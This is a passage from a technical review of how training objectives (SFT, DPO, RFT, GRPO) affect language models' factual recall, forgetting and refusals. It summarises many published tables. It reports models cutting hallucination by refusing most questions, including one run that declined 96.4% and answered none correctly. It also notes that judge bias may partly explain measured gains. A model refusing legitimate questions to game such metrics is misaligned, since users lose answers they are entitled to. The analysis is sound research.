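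A second plot should show accuracy on held-out known facts against the share of Unknown facts learned, with one point per checkpoint. If two arms follow the same line, the objective may change how fast the model learns new facts but not how much harm each new fact does. If one line lies above the other, that arm preserves more old knowledge after learning the same number of new facts. The plot also shows when no match on Unknown fit is possible, because one arm's points never move to the right.

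The gap between SFT and RL may depend on the accuracy at which checkpoints are compared. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured how many of the attention components important to the base model remained important after training. SFT and RL differed little at low accuracy on the new task, but at high accuracy RL preserved 15.8 points more. Comparing checkpoints only at low accuracy would have missed this difference.

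Shenfeld and colleagues plotted old-task against new-task performance for dozens of runs and drew a frontier for each method, showing the best old-task score it achieved at each level of new-task performance. Because a frontier keeps only the best results, including lucky ones, it favours the method with more runs. Their search allowed 80 combinations of settings for SFT and ten for RL, so any advantage from this probably went to SFT, but SFT still forgot more than RL.

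### Learning the same facts with less forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment shows what a comparison at nearly equal Unknown fit can reveal. They ran it both with standard SFT and with self-distillation added. The penalised loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{mean}_j\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_j^{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_j^{\theta}\right).$$

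The teacher is a frozen copy of the model from early in training. At each token position $j$, $p_j^{\text{teacher}}$ and $p_j^{\theta}$ are the two models' probabilities for the next token, calculated at temperature $\tau$. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The main experiment used $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$.

By the end of training, standard SFT had learned 94.6% of the new facts and the penalised version 93.4%. Accuracy on held-out known facts ended at 78.0% under standard SFT, about 15 points below its peak, and at 90.8% with the penalty, about 2 points below its peak.

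The small difference in new facts learned can't explain this gap. Standard SFT lost about 0.16 points of held-out accuracy for each percentage point of new facts it learned. At that rate, learning 1.2 percentage points fewer new facts would reduce the accuracy loss by only about 0.2 points.

The training histories match less well. The penalised arm first trained for an epoch of 500 updates on the Known facts alone, and the model at the end of that epoch became the teacher. The arm then trained on the mixture, including new facts, that standard SFT used from the beginning. This difference could matter because the order of examples can itself affect forgetting. A cleaner control would start from the copy saved after the first epoch and train on the mixture without the penalty.

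Other tests suggest that the penalty caused most of the reduction in forgetting. When Kaplan and colleagues kept the teacher from the same epoch and weakened the penalty, the model forgot more. In the experiment with invented places, they applied the penalty to only 76 possible tokens at each position. The model lost about 3 points on held-out facts when those were the teacher's most likely tokens, and about 10, as under standard SFT, when they were random tokens. A first epoch on Known facts would not explain these differences.

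They also tried the base model as the teacher, without the first epoch on Known facts. This gave the lowest held-out accuracy of any teacher they tested, but the result does not isolate the effect of the first epoch, because the penalty was pulling the model back towards a state where it had not learned the answer format.

Stronger penalties also slowed the learning of new facts. At an early epoch, part of their apparent advantage would have come from the model having learned less, so the comparison has to use the final checkpoints or the whole curve.

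### Updating the same parameters

Arms can also differ in which weights they are allowed to change. Kaplan and colleagues repeated standard SFT with parts of the network frozen. In a transformer, the usual design of a language model, attention layers move information between words, while feed-forward layers process each word separately and are thought to store many facts. The table adds two arms that updated the whole network in other ways:

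| What training changed | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| One of three feed-forward matrices | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| The other two feed-forward matrices | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| All feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Whole network | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Whole network, using LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Whole network, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

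On the recommended plot, the first five rows would lie close to a straight line, with about 1.6 points of held-out accuracy lost for every 10 points of new facts learned. Freezing reduced forgetting because it stopped the model from learning new facts. Self-distillation would lie almost 13 points above the line.

The first five arms used the same objective and the same data. If an SFT arm updated the whole network and an RL arm updated only the attention layers, a 15-point difference could appear even if the objectives had no effect. LoRA alone preserved 5.4 points more than full fine-tuning while learning as many new facts, so comparing SFT on all weights with GRPO on LoRA adapters would also be confounded. Chaudhry avoided this problem by training every arm with LoRA adapters of the same size on the same layers.

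The result for attention layers needs replication. Kaplan and colleagues state in an appendix that training all the attention layers is not enough to prevent forgetting, which contradicts the first row of the table. The Alpaca experiment agrees with the table, since the arm that updated only attention layers ended with 86.0% accuracy on held-out facts, compared with 79.5% for standard SFT.

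## Four training methods on the same factual questions

Researchers who study factual recall rarely keep both the starting model and the training questions fixed while they change the training objective. Yang and colleagues did so in May 2026 with SFT, DPO, RFT and GRPO. They started from instruction-following versions of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They took 10,000 training questions from Natural Questions (real Google searches), 10,000 from TriviaQA, 5,000 from PopQA (which includes many obscure people and things) and 2,000 from SimpleQA. They prompted the models to give a single entity as concisely as possible, and the models did not reason before answering.

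A program listed pairs of similar test and training questions, and a judge model decided whether both asked for the same fact about the same subject. This check removed 310 of 3,610 test questions from Natural Questions, 511 from TriviaQA, 322 from PopQA and six from SimpleQA. Questions that shared only a subject or only an answer stayed in, so a model could still benefit from learning which answers are common.

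### On-policy training and wrong answers

The four methods form a two-by-two design. RFT and GRPO train on answers sampled from the current model, while SFT and DPO use answers collected beforehand. DPO and GRPO also learn from wrong answers, while SFT and RFT learn only from correct ones. GRPO is the only method that samples from the current model and learns from wrong answers, so it should do best if both factors matter.

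It usually did. The table gives accuracy on the test questions, in percent:

| Model | Questions | Base | SFT | DPO | RFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | TriviaQA | 63.5 | 62.4 | 64.4 | 65.2 | 69.9 |
| Llama | Natural Questions | 30.2 | 29.5 | 30.5 | 36.7 | 46.4 |
| Llama | PopQA | 23.5 | 29.5 | 24.5 | 27.8 | 31.4 |
| Llama | SimpleQA | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| OLMo | TriviaQA | 54.9 | 57.7 | 55.6 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
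| OLMo | Natural Questions | 22.8 | 25.4 | 23.1 | 25.3 | 36.9 |
| OLMo | PopQA | 21.1 | 25.7 | 21.3 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| OLMo | SimpleQA | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Qwen | TriviaQA | 49.4 | 51.8 | 52.4 | 53.7 | 59.9 |
| Qwen | Natural Questions | 21.4 | 23.7 | 22.9 | 27.0 | 34.1 |
| Qwen | PopQA | 17.0 | 22.1 | 17.8 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| Qwen | SimpleQA | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

Leaving out SimpleQA, the average gains over the base model were:

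| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers collected beforehand | SFT: 2.7 points | DPO: 1.0 points |
| Answers sampled during training | RFT: 4.3 points | GRPO: 10.1 points |

Going from SFT to DPO lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, while going from RFT to GRPO raised it by 5.8. Yang and colleagues conclude that GRPO's advantage comes from combining on-policy sampling with the use of wrong answers in training.

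The effect of the training objective depends on the data. GRPO's lead over SFT averaged 13.0 points on Natural Questions, 8.0 on TriviaQA and only 1.3 on PopQA, where SFT did better than RFT on two of the three models.

Yang and colleagues report one score for each combination, so the variation between seeds is unknown, though it is unlikely to explain the largest gaps. With 3,300 test questions, the standard error of a difference on Natural Questions is at most about 1.2 points. When they replaced GRPO with PPO, the Natural Questions scores were 46.4%, 37.1% and 32.5%, each within 2 points of the corresponding GRPO score.

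### The failure on SimpleQA

No method made a clear difference on SimpleQA. All the scores were between 3.6% and 5.5%, each with a standard error of about 0.4 points. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of correct rollouts. The training set was also small, but its size can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO on the larger question sets brought little improvement on SimpleQA either.

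Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found much the same with a larger model that reasons before it answers. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with a method similar to GRPO. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA, but only from 3.5% to 4.1% on SimpleQA.

### What the four arms did not share

The arms in Yang and colleagues' experiment shared their questions but differed in several other ways:

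| | SFT | DPO | RFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training answers | true answer | true answer and the base model's most common mistake | one correct sample per question | five scored samples per question |
| New samples | none | none | once per round | throughout training |
| Length | not reported | not reported | up to 15 rounds of one epoch | 8 epochs |
| Stopping rule | not reported | not reported | five rounds without a better validation score | fixed length |

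The paper gives no learning rate for SFT, DPO or RFT and describes no tuning for them, so readers can't tell whether these three methods ran at suitable settings. GRPO used the same settings for every model and question set, so its lead did not depend on tuning it separately for each.

The training curves give some reason to doubt the comparison. SFT quickly learned the training answers while its test accuracy hardly moved, so an earlier checkpoint might have scored differently from a later one. DPO's accuracy stayed flat even on the training questions, although the preferred answers were the true ones. This could mean DPO suits the task poorly, or that the learning rate was too low or the run too short. On Llama, RFT's accuracy peaked early and then collapsed, and the paper does not state which checkpoint the final score came from.

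RFT also made less use of its samples. It kept one correct answer per question whether the model had got one or all five right, so much of its training was on questions the model already answered reliably. GRPO skips a question when all five samples are correct. In the mathematics experiment by Hou and colleagues, SFT improved greatly when it received as many correct solutions per problem as RL had produced. An RFT arm that kept every correct sample would test whether this also holds for factual questions.

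The scoring may favour GRPO too, because the same model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged answers both during GRPO training and in the final test. Human annotators checked 100 answers from before GRPO and 100 from after. The judge never accepted an answer that the annotators rejected, which is good evidence that GRPO did not simply teach the model to get wrong answers accepted. However, the judge rejected 11 of the 56 correct answers from before training and only 5 of the 64 from after. Accuracy in these samples therefore rose from 45% to 59% by the judge's count, but only from 56% to 64% by the annotators' count. The samples are too small for a firm estimate, but part of the measured gain may come from clearer wording rather than better recall.

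Ma and Hewitt's results show how large such an effect can be. Their reward gave full marks for an exact match with the reference answer and half marks for a longer answer that contained it. On TriviaQA, exact matches rose by 27.1 points, while a looser measure that also accepts longer answers rose by 9.9.

GRPO's improvement also depended on the reward. When Yang and colleagues rewarded only exact matches but still tested with the judge, GRPO's gains on Natural Questions fell from 13–16 points to 1–4. Llama trained this way scored 32.1%, below RFT's 36.7%.

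### Wrong answers or fresher samples

RFT drew new samples once per round, while GRPO drew them throughout training. The 5.8-point gap between the two methods could therefore come from GRPO's fresher samples rather than from its use of wrong answers.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, varied the two factors separately. They took PopQA questions that Qwen3-8B had answered wrongly in three attempts and split them by how often the subject and answer appeared together in a large body of text. They trained on facts that never appeared and tested on facts that appeared often, which the model had probably seen but could not recall. The training and test questions also asked for different kinds of facts. Accuracy on the test questions, which was 0% before training by construction, rose to the following levels:

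| New samples | RFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Once, before training | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Once per epoch | – | 7.7% |
| For every batch | 9.6% | 10.1% |

SFT on the true answers reached 1.0%. When RFT and GRPO both drew new samples for every batch, the difference between them was well within chance. Yang and colleagues' version of RFT belongs in the empty cell, so their comparison with GRPO mixes the effect of wrong answers with the effect of fresher samples.

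This result does not fully settle the question for Yang and colleagues' experiment. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues gave every method the same settings, which may have suited some better than others, and tested only questions that the base model had failed. Wrong answers could matter more on an ordinary mix of questions. Running Yang and colleagues' RFT with new samples for every batch would test this directly.

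### SFT and DPO on a model's own answers

An earlier study suggests that the DPO result also depends on where the answers come from. In February 2025, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Memory Alignment*, compared SFT and DPO on Chinese questions that GPT-4 had written from encyclopedia articles. For each question they sampled eight answers from the model. SFT trained on a correct one, and DPO trained on up to eight pairs of a correct and a wrong one. Other arms used the correct and wrong answers that GPT-4 had written with the question. Accuracy on 3,462 test questions was:

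| Method | Correct answers from | Wrong answers from | Qwen2-7B | Baichuan1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| SFT | the model | – | 55.4% | 51.3% |
| DPO | the model | the model | 58.8% | 58.3% |
| SFT | GPT-4 | – | 50.4% | 55.9% |
| DPO | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 55.8% | 49.1% |
| DPO | GPT-4 | the model | – | 5.4% |

With the model's own answers, DPO beat SFT by 3.4 points on Qwen2 and 7.0 on Baichuan1. With GPT-4's answers, DPO still beat SFT on Qwen2 but did worse on Baichuan1. Which objective does better can therefore depend on the source of the answers, even when the questions come from the same list.

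In the last row, Baichuan1 lost almost all its accuracy. GPT-4's answers were short and the model's own were longer, so DPO could lower its loss by pushing the model away from its usual style, regardless of which answer was correct. Yang and colleagues built similar DPO pairs from a true answer in the data set and a mistake by the model. Their prompt asked for a single entity, so the two answers probably differed less in style, which may be why their DPO models stayed close to the base model. Pairs made entirely from the model's own answers might have given DPO a better score.

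The 2025 comparison also has mismatches, both in the training questions and in the number of updates. Qwen2 answered 16,845 of the 24,000 questions correctly at least once, and SFT used those. DPO also needed a wrong answer to each question, so it used only 11,485 and excluded about 5,400 that the model always got right. Both methods trained for one epoch, but DPO made about 660 updates and SFT about 130, because DPO had several pairs per question.

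More updates can't explain DPO's advantage over SFT on Baichuan1. A smaller DPO run reached 57.4% with about 760 updates, while SFT reached 51.3% with about 900. A cleaner test would run SFT on the correct answers from the same questions and pairs that DPO used.

The results give mixed support to the conjecture about unknown facts. GPT-4's answers covered every question, including those the model never got right. SFT on GPT-4's answers was 5.0 points worse than SFT on the model's own answers for Qwen2, but 4.5 points better for Baichuan1.

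### Accuracy without an option to decline

Before training, only about 1% of the answers in the 2025 study were evasive, so a model's hallucination rate was close to 100% minus its accuracy. The same subtraction is riskier for Yang and colleagues' results. Their prompt did not offer the option of declining, and their judge marked every answer correct or incorrect, so a refusal counted as an error.

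On Natural Questions, the share of questions that Llama did not answer correctly fell from 70% to 54% under GRPO. If the base model had declined more than 16% of the questions and the trained model none, the hallucination rate would have risen despite the large gain in accuracy. The change in hallucination rate is even more uncertain on SimpleQA. Amatya and colleagues, who used a different prompt, found that the same Llama model declined 81% of the questions. A model that stopped declining could go from very few wrong answers to nearly all wrong while its accuracy stayed at 5%.

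Accuracy and hallucination can also rise together. In *TruthRL* (2025), SFT on true answers increased both, especially when the model had no retrieved documents. Yang and colleagues' experiment is therefore direct evidence about recall but only indirect evidence about hallucination.

### Repairs by how accessible the answer was

Yang and colleagues also sorted questions by what the base model knew. Before training, they sampled 128 answers to each question, using the same settings as GRPO's rollouts, and called the number of correct answers the question's accessibility. They then took the test questions that the base model got wrong when it chose its most likely answer, and counted how many the model answered correctly after GRPO training.

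On Natural Questions, GRPO corrected about 84% of failed questions with at least 65 correct samples, 52% of those with 9 to 16, and 6–13% of those with none. These were test questions, so GRPO had not rewarded their answers during training. Yang and colleagues infer that training made stored facts easier to retrieve. The trained models solved as many questions in one or two attempts as the base models did in 16 or 32. With 256 attempts, the gap narrowed considerably, which suggests that the base models could already produce most of the corrected answers with enough attempts.

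These repair rates have no control group. The base model nearly gets a question right when 65 of its 128 samples are correct, and almost any further training might lead it to answer some of these questions correctly. Repair rates for the SFT, DPO and RFT models would show how much of the pattern is specific to GRPO. The analysis also leaves out questions that the base model had answered correctly, where SFT on unknown facts does its greatest measured harm, so it can't show how many known facts GRPO damaged.

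### Training on one level of accessibility

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues ran GRPO on subsets of the Natural Questions and TriviaQA training data. Each subset contained questions of one level of accessibility, and they cut the three to the same size. They measured the share of the full gain that each subset recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{subset}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{base}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{base}}}.$$

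| Training questions | Correct samples out of 128 | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccessible | 0 | 83% |
| Partially accessible | 3 to 64 | 70% |
| Highly accessible | 65 or more | 31% |

The experiment excluded questions with one or two correct samples, because such small counts are hard to tell from noise. A set that combined inaccessible and partially accessible questions recovered the full gain on average. Inaccessible questions made up only about 18% of the original training data.

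GRPO learns most from questions the model never got right in 128 samples. This is possible because a correct answer missing from those samples can still appear during training. If the model gives the right answer 0.5% of the time, the chance of at least one correct rollout over eight epochs, with five rollouts each, is $1 - 0.995^{40}$, or about 18%. Once a correct answer appears, GRPO makes it more likely in later rollouts. Consistent with this, the average reward on the inaccessible questions started near zero and rose steadily.

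The same mechanism could explain the failure on SimpleQA if correct answers are much rarer there. Highly accessible questions help less because GRPO also learns nothing from groups in which every answer is correct.

### A possible interaction between objective and stratum

Unknown questions made the worst single-category training set for SFT on PaLM 2, while inaccessible questions made the best one for GRPO. These results suggest that the same unfamiliar questions hurt under SFT but help under GRPO.

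The two experiments differ in too many ways to establish this:

| | SFT on PaLM 2 | GRPO on Llama, OLMo and Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | raw text predictor | follows instructions |
| Prompt | four solved examples | no examples |
| Meaning of "unknown" | no correct answer in 170, over ten prompts | no correct answer in 128, from one prompt |
| Temperature of the samples | 0.5 | 1 |
| Scoring | exact match | judge model |
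| Test for damage to known facts | yes | no |

The definition of "unknown" matters most, because the different temperatures and prompts could make the two labels apply to quite different questions. Even if an interaction is real, it could come from GRPO's filter rather than from how GRPO uses the remaining answers.

Kaplan and colleagues and Becker and colleagues also found the harm to SFT in models other than PaLM. However, Yang and colleagues' SFT models gained 2.7 points on average from data that included inaccessible questions. They did not train SFT on each subset separately, so it is unknown whether those questions reduced the gain.

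No published study appears to have trained models with both SFT and reinforcement learning on different shares of unknown questions and then reported errors for each stratum of test questions. Kaplan and colleagues came closest by comparing standard SFT with self-distillation on the same mixture of known and unknown facts, though neither method is reinforcement learning. Self-distillation beat standard SFT by 13 points on held-out HighlyKnown questions and 15 points on MaybeKnown ones, but had no advantage on WeaklyKnown ones. They used only standard SFT when training on known facts alone, so they could not calculate the full interaction between the training objective and the data mix.

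The study by Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues includes both SFT and GRPO, but only for unknown training facts. The nearest evidence on damage to existing abilities comes from *Retaining by Doing*, in which Chen, Razin and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles. GRPO lowered its performance on other tasks by 0.9 points, while SFT on the model's own correct answers lowered it by 19.5. If GRPO does as little damage when training on factual questions, a model could learn from unfamiliar ones without forgetting many known facts.

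### An experiment that would test it

The test that needs the fewest resources would extend Yang and colleagues' subset experiment, in which they ran GRPO on inaccessible, partially accessible and highly accessible questions. Running SFT on the same three subsets, with the same base models, prompts and judge, would complete a six-arm design.

The main outcome would be how much the effect of the objective changes between the inaccessible (IA) and highly accessible (HA) subsets:

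$$I = \big[H(\text{SFT},\text{IA}) - H(\text{GRPO},\text{IA})\big] - \big[H(\text{SFT},\text{HA}) - H(\text{GRPO},\text{HA})\big],$$

where $H$ is again the hallucination rate. A clearly positive $I$ would support the suggested interaction. If SFT also did best on the inaccessible questions, the contrast with the PaLM result would more likely come from the models, the prompts or the labels.

A seventh arm could test the filter by running SFT on the true answers to only the inaccessible questions that GRPO had answered correctly in at least one sample.

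The researchers should tune each method on each subset, compare whole training curves, and report errors separately for test questions the base model answered correctly.

With the 3,300 test questions from Natural Questions and five training runs per arm, the experiment could detect an interaction of about 5 points, assuming scores vary by 1.6 points between seeds. The existing GRPO runs could supply only one of the five runs, and their test answers would have to be collected again with a prompt that lets the model decline to answer.

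## Separating fewer errors from more refusals

A model can lower its hallucination rate by recalling more facts or by declining more questions. Suppose a test has 600 Known and 400 Unknown questions. The base model answers all of them and gets 400 Known questions right. Three imaginary training methods each reduce its wrong answers from 600 to 450:

| Model | Known: correct / wrong / declined | Unknown: correct / wrong / declined | Hallucination rate | Accuracy on attempted questions |
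|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 400 / 200 / 0 | 0 / 400 / 0 | 60% | 40% |
| Method A | 550 / 50 / 0 | 0 / 400 / 0 | 45% | 55% |
| Method B | 400 / 200 / 0 | 0 / 250 / 150 | 45% | 47% |
| Method C | 300 / 150 / 150 | 0 / 300 / 100 | 45% | 40% |

Method A recalls 150 more facts than the base model. Method B recalls no more, but declines 150 questions that the base model got wrong. Method C declines a quarter of all questions at random, including 100 it would have answered correctly.

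Counting correct, wrong and declined answers over the whole test would separate these three methods, but the totals don't show which questions a model declines. A model trained with a fourth method might decline 150 of the Known questions that the base model got wrong and keep answering every Unknown one. Its totals would be the same as Method B's, but it would be declining questions whose answers better training might help it recall, and guessing on questions where it has no fact to recall. Researchers therefore need to report all three shares for each stratum.

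### Accuracy on attempted questions

Some studies report accuracy on attempted questions, which is the number of correct answers divided by the total of correct and wrong answers. This measure exposes Method C, but it favours a model that answers only the easiest questions. A model that answered one question correctly and refused 999 would score 100%. In the reproduction by Amatya and colleagues, KnowRL's released model improved on this measure by declining most questions.

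The hallucination rate has a similar weakness, since a model can lower it by declining more questions. *TruthRL* reports an experiment in which a simple rule-based checker replaced the judge model during training. The hallucination rate was 3.6%, compared with 19.4% under the judge, but the model answered no questions correctly and declined 96.4% of them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, separate the two ways of reducing errors by following each question from before training to after:

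$$W_{\text{after}} = W_{\text{before}} - (\text{corrected} - \text{broken}) - \text{withheld}.$$

$W$ is the number of wrong answers. "Corrected" counts wrong answers that became right, "broken" counts right answers that became wrong, and "withheld" counts wrong answers that became refusals. For Method A, the calculation is $600 - 150 - 0 = 450$. For Methods B and C, it is $600 - 0 - 150 = 450$.

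B and C can be distinguished by the share of declined questions that the base model had answered incorrectly. This share is 100% for B and 60% for C. The 60% equals the base model's error rate, as expected from random refusals.

### Is "I don't know" part of the data or the objective?

Suppose one arm trains a model with SFT on true answers, including "Hubbard County" for the question about Benedict. Another uses GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If the second model declines more questions and hallucinates less, is the difference due to the training algorithm?

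One view is that the reward for a refusal is part of the training algorithm, because it is part of the quantity that training optimises. Researchers can change this reward without changing any question or reference answer, and "I don't know" never appears in the training file.

The SFT arm also lacked information it could have had. A developer can replace "Hubbard County" with "I don't know" in the training file and keep the same SFT loss. Comparing an SFT arm that always answers with an RL arm that earns more for declining than for a wrong answer therefore changes both the training algorithm and the information about when to decline.

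Researchers can avoid the dispute by treating encouragement to decline as a separate factor and crossing it with the objective:

| | Declining is no better than a wrong answer | Declining is better than a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | true answers to every question | "I don't know" as the target for Unknown questions |
| RL | correct-or-wrong reward | three-level reward |

Comparisons within a row measure the effect of encouraging refusals, and comparisons within a column measure the effect of the objective. The encouragement should also be equally strong in both rows. If the rewards for a correct, declined and wrong answer are $r_c$, $r_d$ and $r_w$, a model that is right with probability $p$ earns more on average by answering when

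$$p > \frac{r_d - r_w}{r_c - r_w}.$$

With rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, answering scores better on average than refusing only if the model's chance of being right is above 50%. With KnowRL's correctness scores of +2, +1 and −1, this threshold is 67%. An SFT data set also has a threshold, which depends on which questions researchers relabel with refusals. If they relabel only questions that the base model never gets right, the model learns to answer even questions that it would get right one time in a hundred. To match the 50% threshold, they would have to relabel every question that the base model gets right less than half the time.

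GRPO applies the threshold only approximately, because it compares rollouts within a group. Suppose one of five rollouts is correct, one is a refusal and three are wrong. The average reward is −0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.8, so the advantages are +1.75 for the correct answer, +0.5 for the refusal and −0.75 for each wrong answer. Training therefore makes both the correct answer and the refusal more likely.

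*KARL* (2026) reports that groups containing only wrong answers and refusals, which always favour the refusals, mostly determine what the model learns about refusing. It also reports that a fixed three-level reward can make the model refuse far too often early in training and not recover afterwards.

### The four arms in TruthRL

*TruthRL* includes a version of each of the four arms. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions with accompanying web pages. Both RL arms used GRPO, with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A refusal earned −1 under the correct-or-wrong reward and 0 under the three-level reward. One SFT arm trained on true answers. The other, R-Tuning, used "I don't know" as the target for any question where all 256 of the base model's samples were wrong.

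Without retrieved documents, the Llama results on CRAG were as follows (the declined share is what remains after correct and wrong answers):

| Arm | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| SFT, true answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0.0% |
| SFT, R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| RL, correct-or-wrong reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| RL, three-level reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

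The hallucination rate is 54.8 points lower with three-level RL than with ordinary SFT. If the first change is to encourage refusals and the second is to switch the objective, the encouragement accounts for 31.6 points and the objective for 23.2. In the reverse order, the figures are 40.9 and 13.9. For Qwen, the total difference is 67.0 points, of which encouragement accounts for 53.8 or 55.8, depending on the order. On both models, most of the reduction comes from encouraging refusals, which SFT can also do.

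The three-level reward did not improve Llama's closed-book recall. Compared with the base model, wrong answers fell by 28.2 points and correct answers fell by 1.4 points. The drop in hallucination that the researchers emphasise, from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from tests with retrieved documents. In those tests, correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, so the increase in correct answers accounts for about a third of the drop.

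Ordinary SFT raised both Llama's accuracy and its hallucination rate on CRAG when the model had documents, but lowered its accuracy by 11.2 points when it had none.

The arms shared a starting model, training questions, a judge and a test prompt that allowed "I don't know", but they differed in learning rate and batch size. The SFT arms trained for one epoch at five times the learning rate of the RL arms. The researchers searched over several settings but do not report how long the RL arms trained, how much tuning each method received or how much results varied between seeds.

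The answer format may matter more than these settings. The RL models reasoned before answering, while the SFT models were trained on reference answers. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, ordinary SFT reduced Llama's accuracy from 83.0% to 16.3%, which suggests that the model had largely stopped reasoning. R-Tuning reduced accuracy to 2.4%, and the resulting model declined to answer 91.3% of the problems.

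An RFT arm supports this explanation. It applied the SFT loss to the model's own reasoning, including reasoning that ended in "I don't know" for questions the model never got right. The trained model kept 79.5% accuracy on GSM8K and answered 40.4% of the closed-book CRAG questions correctly. Its CRAG score was 2.4 points below that of RL with the correct-or-wrong reward, while ordinary SFT was 13.9 points below. Much of the objective's apparent effect on accuracy could therefore come from the training text.

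### Changing only the reward for declining

The researchers also varied the reward for a refusal while keeping the questions and GRPO the same. These results are for Llama on CRAG with retrieved documents:

| Reward for declining | Threshold for answering | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
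| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Every increase in the reward reduced both wrong and correct answers, but the trade-off worsened as the reward rose. Raising it from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct answers by 1.1. Raising it from 0 to +0.5 reduced wrong answers by only 3.6 points and correct answers by 6.1.

The paper's main score is the correct share minus the wrong share, and it is highest when the reward for refusals is 0. This is unsurprising, since the score is the average three-level reward. A medical team that considers one wrong answer as bad as five missed correct ones would prefer a reward of +0.5.

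Another variant used the labels from R-Tuning in the reward. On questions that the base model had never answered correctly, a refusal earned +1 and any other reply earned −1. Adding this rule to the correct-or-wrong reward lowered the hallucination rate from 39.5% to 30.6%, but adding it to the three-level reward raised the rate from 19.4% to 21.9%. So the labels helped only when the reward did not already favour declining over a wrong answer.

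DPO's pairs can also encourage the model to decline. The researchers ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer on questions the model never answered correctly, and a correct answer above a wrong one on the rest. After three rounds with new pairs, DPO got 57.5% of questions right, slightly more than three-level RL, but it declined only 13.0% and got 29.5% wrong. A fourth round raised the share of wrong answers to 33.9%.

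### One "I don't know" data set for several methods

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared SFT, DPO, PPO and two other training methods on Llama-2-7b-chat. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question. If all ten were correct, the target was one of the model's own correct answers. Otherwise it was a fixed refusal, so even a question the model got right nine times out of ten counted as unknown.

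The methods shared this data set only in part. SFT used all 78,899 training examples as targets. DPO, PPO and best-of-ten sampling started from a model trained with SFT on half of the examples, and used the other half for preference data. Best-of-ten sampling trains a reward model to choose among ten answers at test time. Hindsight instruction relabelling pooled ten versions of the data set, each with a different threshold for "known", plus one consisting entirely of refusals.

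SFT also ran for up to ten epochs and DPO for one, and SFT's learning rate was 200 times DPO's. DPO included a small SFT term to stop the model from garbling the refusal.

The paper's main score adds correct answers to refusals on questions labelled unknown:

| | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: unknown and declined | TriviaQA: score | Natural Questions: correct | Natural Questions: unknown and declined | Natural Questions: score |
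|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% | 15.9% | 54.0% | 69.9% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% | 20.9% | 45.6% | 66.5% |
| PPO | 35.9% | 40.6% | 76.5% | 23.1% | 42.1% | 65.2% |

DPO and PPO score higher than SFT on TriviaQA but lower on Natural Questions. They answer more questions than SFT, which helps their scores less on Natural Questions because the base model didn't know 75% of its questions, compared with 55% for TriviaQA. A single score therefore depends on the mix of questions in the test as well as on the model.

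A wrong answer and an unnecessary refusal also lower the score equally. DPO's remaining 22.1% on TriviaQA combines the two, so its hallucination rate could be anywhere from 0% to 22.1%. Cheng and colleagues give the breakdown for SFT, which is 6.0% wrong answers and 19.2% refusals on known questions.

They then trained the same model with SFT on labels made for a different model, Baichuan2. Wrong answers fell to 1.7%, but correct answers fell from 28.6% to 8.9%, and refusals on known questions rose to 36.4%. Baichuan2's labels would look better than the model's own if hallucination rate were the only measure.

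### Changing the data and keeping the algorithm

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether "I don't know" labels could prevent the harm from long training. They took the half-Unknown training set for PaLM 2-S and replaced every Unknown answer with "I don't know". Accuracy on attempted questions was 61.8% at early stopping and still 61.8% after 50 epochs. The shares of all test questions are more informative:

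| Training labels and stopping point | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| True answers, 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0.0% |
| "I don't know" for Unknown, early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" for Unknown, 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

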